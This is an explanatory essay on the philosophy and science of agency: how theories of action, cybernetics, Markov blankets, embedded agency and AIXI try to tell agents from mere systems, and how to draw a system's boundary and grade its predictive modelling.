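# How to tell an agent from a mere system: embeddedness, prediction and intentional influence on outcomes

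## What the question is, and the three criteria offered as an answer

In philosophy and the sciences of behaviour, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that only undergoes and causes events. Hardly anyone disputes that adult humans are agents and rivers are not. People disagree about what humans have that rivers lack, and about whether a bacterium, a thermostat, a company or a computer program has it too.

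It is sometimes easy to tell acting from merely being moved. One woman walks across a railway platform, while a crowd pushes another the same few metres. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one person raises an arm to get a book from the top of the bookcase, while another's arm goes up because somebody else has lifted the wrist. A bacterium swims towards sugar, while a grain of silt about the same size drifts alongside it on the current. The two movements in each pair can follow exactly the same path, so the path cannot be what distinguishes them.

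Causing things to happen is also not enough to make something an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, since any two things that interact change each other. In this sense, the river acts on its banks and the silt acts on the water. A useful definition has to be narrower, and it has to apply to any candidate without assuming in advance whether that candidate is an agent. The neutral word for a candidate is "system", which means any set of parts that someone treats as one thing, whether or not it is an agent.

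### The standard theory of action

Most philosophers who write on the question in English start from what human beings do on purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 gave this approach its modern form, and two of their claims make up the standard conception of action. The first is that intentional action is basic, and everything else we do counts as action because of its link to something intentional. For example, if you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, you alert him unintentionally, but alerting him is still something you did. Anscombe and Davidson held that there is only one event, intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Alvin Goldman allowed for two actions, with the intentional one generating the other. On both views, alerting the burglar counts as an action only because you turned on the light intentionally.

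Their other claim links acting intentionally to acting for a reason. In the early version of the view, a reason has the form of an argument whose premises are a goal and a belief about how to reach it. For example, I want light and this switch gives light, so I press the switch.

The standard theory of action adds that behaviour is action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. ("In the right way" excludes cases where an intention leads to a movement by a fluke, though philosophers have had great trouble specifying what the phrase means.) A being is then an agent if it is organised so that such states would produce such movements. The woman in the crowd has beliefs and desires, but they do not cause her movement across the platform.

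Davidson at first took an intention to be just a desire together with a suitable belief. Michael Bratman and many others have since argued that intentions are distinct states, with a role in planning that desires and beliefs cannot fill. A minority of philosophers accept the standard conception but reject the causal theory, holding that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it.

Critics have attacked the theory from opposite sides. David Velleman argues that it is too weak because people can disown the motive that moves them, so causation by a motive does not guarantee that the person takes part. Alfred Mele seems right to reply that someone who gives in to a craving he despises has still acted, though badly, and that the theory is meant to explain acting at all rather than acting at one's best.

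The objection that the theory is too demanding is more serious, at least for anyone who wants to classify animals and microbes. Beliefs, desires and intentions are normally understood as mental representations, states whose content can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have them, which leaves humans as the only agents. Others ascribe them to animals wherever they best explain the animal's behaviour, but that test is often inconclusive. Kim Sterelny has pointed out that a drive, a simpler mechanism without content, can sometimes explain the behaviour as well as a desire does. The theory also requires that the creature be able to combine these states as premises in practical reasoning. A chimpanzee may be able to do this, but it is hard to see how a bacterium could.

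Some philosophers raise the same objection about people. A driver changing gear or a jazz musician responding to a phrase does not seem to consult any representation of a goal. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required conscious deliberation, and that such habits serve longer-term intentions, such as getting home. This is a good answer for the driver, but it does not help with the bacterium, which has no longer-term intentions for its swimming to serve.

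Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces the difficulty to taking intentional human action as the model, which makes it hard to give any positive account of more elementary agency. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) argues that if we recognise purpose in our own behaviour, it is not obvious why we should rule it out for simpler organisms. This shifts the burden of proof to those who would rule it out, but it hardly shows that cells have purposes.

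The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a compromise. The standard theory may describe one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, while the simplest kind, minimal agency, may not require beliefs, desires or consciousness. This compromise still needs an account of what minimal agency is.

### The three-part definition

One proposal comes from *The Mechanics of Agency*, a post of May 2025 from the blog Axio. It sets three criteria for genuine agency:

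1. Embeddedness. The system exists within an environment and interacts with it. It has a boundary, the line that divides it from its surroundings, and energy and information cross that boundary continuously.
2. Predictive modelling. Something inside the system represents its situation, forecasts what will follow and evaluates the possible outcomes.
3. Intentional biasing. The system has preferences or goals, and its behaviour makes the preferred outcomes more likely, in a way that is not random.

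The three criteria are meant to separate agents from systems that merely react to the present state of things. An agent, on this account, changes what it does because of a state it anticipates. The criteria also define a "Minimal Viable Agent" as the simplest system that meets all three. The favoured candidates are very small reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Single-celled organisms also qualify, because they can steer by chemical traces, stop responding to a repeated stimulus and seek out resources.

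Moreno's *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest one that could exist, whether made in a laboratory or formed at the origin of life. Axio's definition suggests the more radical search, for the simplest possible agent, but the candidates it offers all already exist.

The proposal has only the authority of a blog post. The wording above comes from a summary in an online archive of notes on Axio, which names no author for the post. The archive's page *Axionic Agency Research* attributes the notes to an AI system, and *Axio Archive Study* (2026) dates their completion to February 2026 and gives axionic.org as the source. The archive's summary of an earlier series from the blog, *Physics of Agency* (2026), contains the same three elements. It describes agency as a physical process in which an embedded agent with an internal model of possible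 futures amplifies some branches of the multiverse over others. That version uses the word "agent" to define agency, and it depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the later post's three criteria do not require.

The three criteria have more trouble with the second problem, because "intentional" is the word that Anscombe and Davidson set out to explain. If the third criterion uses it in their sense, an agent needs beliefs and desires after all, and the single-celled organisms that the post counts as agents are excluded. If it means only "directed at a goal and not random", a thermostat arguably qualifies. A middle reading could count influence as intentional when it occurs because the system aims at the outcome, and not by accident or by fixed reaction. That reading works only if one can say what aiming is without assuming an agent that does it.

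Even so, the list is a good way to organize an inquiry, because it breaks one vague question into several that people in different fields have studied separately, often with better tools than those in the post.

### Earlier definitions, and a rival

None of the three criteria was new. *The Four Squares of Agency* (2025), published on a personal blog two months before the Axio post, reduces agency to the ability to predict outcomes and the ability to influence them, both of which come in degrees. It credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with much of the inspiration. The academic sources of these ideas are much older.

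In the mid-1990s programmers began to talk about "software agents", and colleagues kept asking how these differed from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions and found no agreement among them. The best known, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that this covers every program if its input counts as perceiving and its output as acting. Pattie Maes of MIT also required goals and a complex, changing environment. Others required persistence over time, reasoning, or the ability to communicate.

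Their own definition requires an autonomous agent to belong to an environment, and to go on sensing and changing it for the sake of "its own agenda". What the agent does must also make a difference to what it senses later. This includes embeddedness, and the agenda is a forerunner of intentional biasing. A payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then lies idle until called again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, though one that monitors the typing and corrects it as the writer goes might qualify. Agency also depends on the surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light.

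Franklin and Graesser's definition only hints at prediction. The clause about later sensing could mean that the system foresees the effects of its actions, but when they apply it to the payroll program, they ask only whether such effects occur. A loop from output back to input is enough. A thermostat has such a loop, and they accept, with some discomfort, that it is an agent.

Prediction has a larger place in a much older paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed a single way of classifying the behaviour of animals and machines. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The classification divides behaviour in successive steps. Behaviour is active if the object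 itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, and otherwise random. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive.

A clock is orderly and serves its owner's purposes, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition to reach. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose of its own in this sense. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, but the three men saw no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse does extrapolate, since it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A person who throws a stone at a moving target must make a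 second-order prediction, because they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

The 1943 paper contains all the materials of the three-part definition, arranged differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour rather than things, and they left it to the investigator to separate the object from its surroundings. More important, they treated prediction as a refinement that only some purposeful behaviour has, whereas Axio requires it. Their amoeba has a purpose but does not predict, so it would fail a test that the blog post takes single-celled organisms to pass. Either the biology or the meaning of "predict" has changed since 1943, and probably both have. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, goes further than Axio and treats the ability to model the results of one's possible actions as the essential property of agents,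 natural and artificial.

The most developed rival account also has three criteria, but does not include prediction. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires a system to define its own individuality rather than depend on an observer for its unity, to be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and to regulate this activity by some norm, the most basic being its own continued existence. Very simple protocells can meet these conditions, but the robots of the time did not. By Axio's criteria, a small learning program is a promising candidate for agency, but by those of Barandiaran and colleagues it is not an agent unless its activity helps to keep it in existence.

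### What a definition has to do, and what depends on it

The obvious way to judge a definition of an agent is to check whether it sorts the clear cases correctly. It can go wrong by counting a non-agent as an agent, a false positive, or by leaving an agent out, a false negative. Critics could object that the standard theory wrongly excludes some animals, and that Franklin and Graesser's definition wrongly includes some household appliances. The test is limited because our sense of which cases are clear is not wholly reliable. In a well-known experiment of 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily describe moving geometrical shapes as if the shapes had desires and intentions. Franklin and Graesser also suspected that every definition they had collected, as well as their own, grew out of the particular agents its author had in mind.

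A definition must also avoid terms that are as obscure as the one it defines. Barandiaran and colleagues mainly criticize earlier definitions for using "sensing", "action" and "goal" as if these were already clear. For Stuart Kauffman, for instance, what makes something an agent is that it can act on its own behalf. Someone unsure whether a bacterium is an agent will be just as unsure whether it acts, and whether it does so on its own behalf. The remedy is to replace such words with something one can check, but the stricter the substitute, the more likely it is to be narrower or broader than the everyday word.

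Finally, a definition should suit its purpose. Russell and Norvig offered theirs as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, similarly treats calling something an agent as a modelling choice that is good to the extent that it yields predictions. The intentional stance is Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A realist will object that a prediction can succeed for the wrong reasons, and that there is still a fact about what goes on inside the thing.

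People distinguish agents from mere systems for different purposes. One is explanation. If the woman on the platform walked, we can ask for her reason, but if the crowd pushed her, we can ask only for the cause. Another is prediction. If a system has a goal and can find new routes to it, blocking one route will not stop it for long, whereas a river behind a dam rises and spills over wherever the bank is lowest. The essay *Why do we care about agency for alignment* argues that treating capable AI systems as agents may be the simplest way to predict them, and that people who would rather build mere tools need to understand agency well enough not to build an agent by accident. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) adds that such systems are useful and dangerous for the same reason. A user can give one an end goal without specifying the steps, so the system must find its own sub-goals, which the user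 may not have foreseen.

Responsibility requires more than agency. We demand reasons from a man who chases us down the street, and blame him if he has none, but we don't do this with a rolling barrel. A dog is an agent but isn't answerable in the way the man is, so agency is at most one of several conditions of responsibility. Agency is tied even more loosely to moral standing. A creature that could suffer but never act would have a claim on our concern, and a chess program that pursues checkmate may have none. Whether a loose criterion of agency is acceptable therefore depends on the setting. It may be harmless for an engineer to call a thermostat an agent, but it would be absurd for a court to do so.

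### The order of the steps

The three criteria have a natural order. The boundary comes first, because we can't say what a system predicts until we have settled which parts belong to it. Next we look inside the boundary for a predictive model, meaning something that carries information about what will happen next, given what the system does. Single-celled organisms are the best place to find out how simple such a model can be. Then we look at the system's influence on outcomes, meaning the difference it makes to how likely they are. We can try to measure that influence without asking about aims. It makes sense to ask whether the influence is intentional only after these steps.

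A verdict reached in this way needs two checks. The first is whether another observer, with other purposes or better information, might reach a different verdict. The second is whether the case resembles those in which the criteria tend to go wrong. The report covers language models and the AI agents built from them last because they raise difficulties at every step.

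## How to draw the line between a system and its surroundings

Taken literally, the first criterion, embeddedness, is easy to satisfy. A rock on a hillside has a surface that divides it from the air. It absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night, and the light it reflects carries information about its shape. Rivers, corpses and parked cars also satisfy the criterion. Read this way, it excludes only things outside the physical world, such as numbers, characters in novels, and algorithms considered apart from any machine that runs them. Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent be part of an environment is equally weak, so they rely on their clauses about sensing, acting and having an agenda to exclude the rock.

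A stronger reading requires the system to maintain its own boundary. If frost splits a rock, nothing in the rock resists the break or repairs it. A bacterium builds its membrane from materials it takes in, and falls apart if it stops doing so. The stronger reading excludes rocks, rivers and cars, but it also excludes every robot built so far, so anyone who adopts it has already taken a side on artificial agents. The Axio post seems to intend the weaker reading, since it counts small learning programs as agents.

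### Individuality, activity and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues give the most careful defence of the strong reading. They start from the fact that an observer can draw a line around anything. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together and hooks hold a clock together, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on what people use it for.

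Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism's identity is its own. If a thing were an individual only because an observer marked it off, the observer, who must also be an individual, would need a second observer, who would need a third, and so on without end.

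The regress argument shows that some individuals must mark themselves off from their surroundings, but not that every agent must. An engineer who is an individual in her own right could draw a robot's boundary, and the regress would stop with her. To deny that the robot is an agent, one has to add that an agent's identity can't come from another individual, which is close to the point in dispute.

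A system marks itself off from its surroundings when it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can go on. A plant depends on sunlight, but sunlight is not part of the plant because the sun does not depend on the plant in return. The test gives odd results in some cases. A beaver depends on its dam, and the dam would decay without the beaver, so the dam may count as part of the animal. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such tools and altered surroundings are part of the agent. A candle flame may also pass the test, since its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour supplies the heat.

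Their next condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent be the source of its activity. The source isn't always whatever supplies the energy. The wind does nearly all the work of moving a gliding bird, but it is the bird, slightly adjusting its wings, that is flying somewhere. We could instead test statistically whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings, but this test would probably not distinguish a woman who dives off a cliff from one who falls off it unless we could observe many nearly identical dives and falls. The two women differ physically for only a split second, after which gravity and air resistance govern both descents.

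Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the system and its environment alike. The functions F and G also depend on a set of background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. An agent can sometimes change some of these conditions by changing its own state, as the diver does when she pushes off. The environment typically does not do this, though it may by accident. The bird meets this second condition for agency because a small movement of its wings changes how the wind carries it. An admitted weakness is that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a background condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so the second condition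 depends on an observer, which the first was meant to avoid.

The remaining condition is normativity. In a Parkinson's tremor the person's own muscles supply the energy and the movement starts inside the body, but nobody would call it an action. What it lacks is a norm, a standard by which the movement could succeed or fail. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation, whereas a bacterium can fail to find food. The norm must also be the system's own, and for the simplest agents it comes from what they need in order to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system which optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. They apply the three conditions to five cases:

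| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

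Whether a system counts as an agent is judged one interaction at a time. The person with the tremor is an agent when she reaches for a cup, and the kitten is one when it crawls towards its mother. Under the full definition, a system is therefore an agent for a particular coupling with its environment. The system must be a self-sustaining network of the kind described, and it must alter the coupling in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

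On this view, being alive is enough to count as a self-sustaining network, but it isn't necessary, because patterns of nerve activity, habits and social practices might also form such networks. This helps with the case of a hunger striker, which would otherwise seem to refute the view because her action threatens her own body. She can be described as maintaining a political identity instead. But this makes the test much looser, since it is hard to think of any persistent behaviour that doesn't sustain some habit. Reflexes are also difficult to classify, because they serve the animal but may work independently of the rest of it.

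### Statistical boundaries

To apply the strong reading, an investigator has to know which processes keep which others going. A quite different approach promises to find boundaries by statistics. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket, a tool for reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else irrelevant to predicting them. If we call the variables of interest the inside, and those beyond the blanket the outside, then

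P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

In words, inside and outside are independent of each other given the blanket.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Markov blankets with a burglar alarm example, simplified here to four variables. Movement in a house can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones the owner if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there has been no alarm. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Suppose he phones nine times in ten when the alarm is ringing and his tinnitus is quiet. Someone who knows both facts will put the chance of a call at nine in ten, even after learning that a burglar was moving about.

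In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the alarm therefore includes John's tinnitus, since either can cause him to phone. The tinnitus doesn't affect the alarm, but once we know that John has phoned, learning that his ears weren't ringing makes it more likely that the alarm went off.

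In the 2010s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston began to treat Markov blankets as the boundaries of living things, although the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't involve agents or physical edges. This was part of his free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist. In a 2013 simulation, particles moved through a fluid under short-range forces until they formed a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and computed their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues are not convinced, because when forces act only at short range, the particles that shield a cluster will naturally lie around it. They also point out that Friston left the mechanical forces between particles out of his record, and that a different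 threshold for what counts as a connection would have changed the result.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" mainly objects that a Markov blanket is part of a model and not an organism's physical boundary, just as contour lines are part of a map and not of the mountain. The paper calls the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argues that people have moved from the first to the second without justification.

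Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can set them off. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it falls within the blanket, just as John's tinnitus falls within the blanket of the alarm. The patient's boundary then includes the doctor's hammer. Starting from the spinal nerve cells instead puts a passer-by who kicks the leg in the blanket. A more detailed model doesn't solve the problem, because however close to the brain we place the last outside cause, whether at the skin, a nerve ending or a single ion channel, a finer model can include one that is closer.

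Defenders have replied in several ways. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change randomly over time. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a middle position, that a modeller may start with a blanket as a convenience and gradually add claims about mechanism until the model describes something real. That is reasonable, but the evidence about mechanism then justifies the boundary, and the blanket only records it. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), defining blankets over whole paths through time, rather than over states at a moment, resolves several of the mathematical objections.

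A physical boundary may not be a statistical boundary, or Markov blanket. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of water passing through a membrane until the concentrations on the two sides match. The membrane is a physical barrier, but the two sides become correlated. A Markov blanket allows such a correlation only if it disappears once we know the blanket's state. The membrane at any one moment keeps no full record of what has passed through it, so knowing its state need not make the correlation disappear. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) also questions whether, in systems out of equilibrium, a blanket arises wherever inside and outside lack a direct connection. Living things are always out of equilibrium, so this doubt applies to them.

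For anyone looking for agents, the bigger problem is that Markov blankets may be too common. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends the free energy principle by pointing to a proof that essentially all systems have Markov blankets as the number of their dimensions grows, if we count "soft" blankets, which leak a little. If he is right, the objection that some interesting systems lack blankets fails, but finding a blanket hardly helps identify agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) gives a Markov blanket to a cup, and has to add that the cup's blanket is a different kind of boundary from its user's.

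Conditional independence is also symmetrical. If a blanket shields a bacterium from the pond, it also shields the pond from the bacterium, so the equation can't be used to tell which of them is the agent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the same objection to standard models in which agent and environment are two machines of the same type, each taking the other's output as its input. It proposes drawing the important line between levels of organisation inside the system instead of at the edge of the body.

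We must also be able to trace a boundary over time. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If two gliders collide and one emerges, a method that picks out patterns separately at each moment cannot determine which of them survived. Friston's 2013 version has this problem. Biehl proposes to pick out whole histories instead, as patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Computing this for a large system is infeasible without drastic approximation. He also notes that a soap bubble has this property without being an agent, so the property does not seem to be enough to distinguish agents from other things.

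### The player outside the game and the agent inside the world

Embeddedness also affects how an agent can think. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can keep in mind every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, so her situation differs from his in four connected ways.

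Emmy, an embedded agent, has no fixed channels for input and output. If the world contains an exact copy of her, for instance, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or two. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, which would have to include Emmy herself and the model in her head.

An agent that is part of the world can reason about itself, and this causes a problem. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. A standard way to evaluate the alternative is to calculate what would probably happen given that it takes the five, but this requires dividing by the probability that it takes the five, which is zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof can even end up taking the five. It may prove that taking the ten would gain it nothing, because in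 logic any statement of the form "if I take the ten, then ..." is true when the agent does not take the ten. People choose the larger bill without trouble, but nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of how they do it.

Finally, Emmy is made of parts, like everything around her, so other things can damage or alter her, she can try to improve herself, and some part of her may start to work against the rest.

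These properties are mostly consequences of being embedded, and they make poor tests for agency. A pebble is smaller than the world and made of parts. Only the requirement that a system reason about itself would exclude the pebble, and it would also exclude a bacterium. The properties do limit what the next criterion, prediction, can require, because no embedded agent can have a complete predictive model of its world.

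### Should the criterion exclude AIXI?

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he defined in 2000, is a mathematically exact version of Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and initially gives each a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start out more probable. As observations arrive, environments that predicted them badly lose weight. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments by their current weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the initial weighting, although AIXI does not do best in every environment.

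No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, and AIXI considers only computable environments, so it cannot appear in any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

If embeddedness is a requirement, AIXI is not an agent, even though theorists use it as the upper limit of intelligence in agents. AIXI is a rule for choosing actions, and a rule doesn't act unless something follows it. But a physical machine shouldn't be excluded because it reasons as AIXI does. A robot running a cut-down version of AIXI would be part of the world even if its model left the robot out, and it could still cut off its own power by driving over its cable. A bacterium is also embedded, though it has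 no idea of itself. The criterion should therefore be whether a system is in the world, regardless of whether it represents itself as being there.

Recent work also suggests that an idealised reasoner need not stand outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. In one very simple world, each observation repeats the last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to what it has observed falls towards zero, so it never properly learns the rule. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make it fail, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce one itself. After a technical correction that makes its probabilities add up to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class.

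A world that contains a second AIXI is a harder case, because the second is uncomputable and so lies outside the first one's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agents themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it, to ensure that such agents can form correct expectations about each other. When two identical copies must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, each should defect according to standard game theory, because defecting gives a better result whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and so cooperate.

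Agents of this kind are made of the same stuff as their world, but they still have unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption too. Its agent is a finite automaton inside a much larger computation, such as the Game of Life. A cell's next state in the Game of Life depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, so those neighbours form its boundary for one step. The boundary for two steps is wider. An automaton whose boundary coincides with its inputs is equivalent to an ordinary agent in an environment that it can only partly observe. The paper proves that some patterns of behaviour are always out of the automaton's reach because it is finite. But every finite patch of the grid, even a blank one, has a boundary in this sense, so a boundary marks a place to look for an agent without being evidence that one is there.

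*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) starts with the agent and environment as a single joint process with no outside input, and derives a model of each from it. The joint process determines these models only for situations that arise in it, so a convention has to define them for all other situations. Emmy's trouble with the five-dollar bill arises for the same reason, because her world contains no outcome for an action she doesn't take.

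### Choosing a boundary before testing

No method yet finds the right boundary automatically, so the investigator has to propose one. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) includes the boundary, the scale of observation and the length of time in the specification of an experiment. Calling something an agent does not settle any of them. Specifying all three is good practice outside the laboratory too.

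The line around a robot vacuum cleaner could enclose, for example, the control chip, the whole machine, the machine with its charging dock, or the machine with the household that empties and repairs it. It is best to list these options and choose one before applying any test. Otherwise, an analyst may be tempted to move the line until the system passes, for example by counting the dock as part of the robot when asking whether it maintains itself, and as part of the surroundings when asking whether it seeks out power. The choice also affects whether the system includes a predictive model. If the robot's map of the rooms is on a company's server, a line around the casing leaves out the best candidate for such a model.

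The next step is to repeat the test with the other entries. On the weak reading, every version of the vacuum cleaner is embedded, so the choice of boundary makes no difference at this stage. On the strong reading, the chip and the machine fail because neither replaces its worn parts. Adding the dock lets the system keep its battery charged, which is a small part of its upkeep. Adding the household may produce something that maintains itself, but mainly because it includes people, who were already agents, so this result isn't evidence about the machine. When the result depends on the boundary, the answer should name the boundary, for example by stating that the household, rather than the cleaner alone, keeps the cleaner running.

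## How to decide whether a system predicts

The second criterion is that something inside the boundary is a predictive model. People use "predictive model" to mean several different abilities, and a system can have the easier ones without the harder ones. Whether a thermostat meets the criterion, for instance, depends almost entirely on which ability we mean.

### Four grades of prediction

The weakest criterion for prediction is correlation with the future. A falling barometer carries information about tomorrow's rain, and a crack in a dam carries information about next month's flood. This criterion excludes very little, because almost everything correlates with something that happens later. It also leaves out the effects of the system's own actions, which a predictive model has to cover. A barometer's reading carries no information about what would happen if the barometer did something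 else.

A system reaches the second grade if it behaves as if it had a model. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, and an observer can describe it as expecting the room to warm up. The description may fit perfectly even if no part of the thermostat corresponds to that expectation.

At the third grade, the system encodes a model that somebody else could extract. For example, a taxi driver might take the quickest route to any address at any hour purely by habit. A researcher could reconstruct a map of the city and its traffic from the driver's choices, although the driver never consults one. At the fourth grade, the system itself uses a model to compare possible actions. A chess program does this when it works out where several moves would lead and chooses between them on that basis.

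| Grade | What has to be true | How to check | A case that gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlating with the future | The system's present state carries information about later events | Record both and look for a correlation | Barometer |
| Behaving as if it had a model | An observer can assign beliefs to its states that stay consistent as the states change | Look for such an assignment | Thermostat |
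| Encoding a model | Its choices over many goals reveal the odds in its surroundings | Set it either-or goals and watch its first move | Driver who goes by habit |
| Using a model | Its predictions about several possible actions cause it to choose one | Alter a prediction and see whether the choice follows | Chess program |

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, propose a different scale. They treat modelling as the hallmark of agency, and their lowest level is sorting incoming data into categories. Higher levels add feedback between a system's models, then the use of stored patterns, and finally the simulation of situations that may never arise. Four electrons might have enough structure to qualify for the lowest level, and Barzegar and colleagues allow that even one electron could in principle. The scale may therefore be useful for ranking agents,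 but it does little to distinguish them from mere systems.

Axio's definition requires the fourth grade, because a system must evaluate the outcomes it forecasts and act accordingly. Some of Axio's own examples don't fit this well. The simplest reinforcement learning programs keep a score for each action in each situation, adjust it according to the reward that follows, and pick the action with the highest score. The score forecasts reward, but the program doesn't forecast what the world will be like afterwards. Either these programs fail the criterion, or it must be read more loosely than it is worded. The third grade is still useful as evidence, because one can sometimes establish it from behaviour alone, whereas establishing the fourth usually requires examining how the system works inside.

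### The good regulator theorem

If success at control guaranteed a model, we could tell that a system had one without looking inside it. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, seemed to offer this guarantee in 1970. They claimed in the title of their paper that any good regulator of a system, meaning anything that keeps some quantity steady, must be a model of that system. According to *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), they concluded that designing a regulator without first building a model was pointless.

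Their proof concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator that is already as good as possible sometimes gives different responses to the same state, those responses must all lead to the same outcome, so it could drop all but one of them without doing worse. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby count such a rule as a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes the simplest optimal regulator as a "homomorphic image" of the system, roughly a coarse copy.

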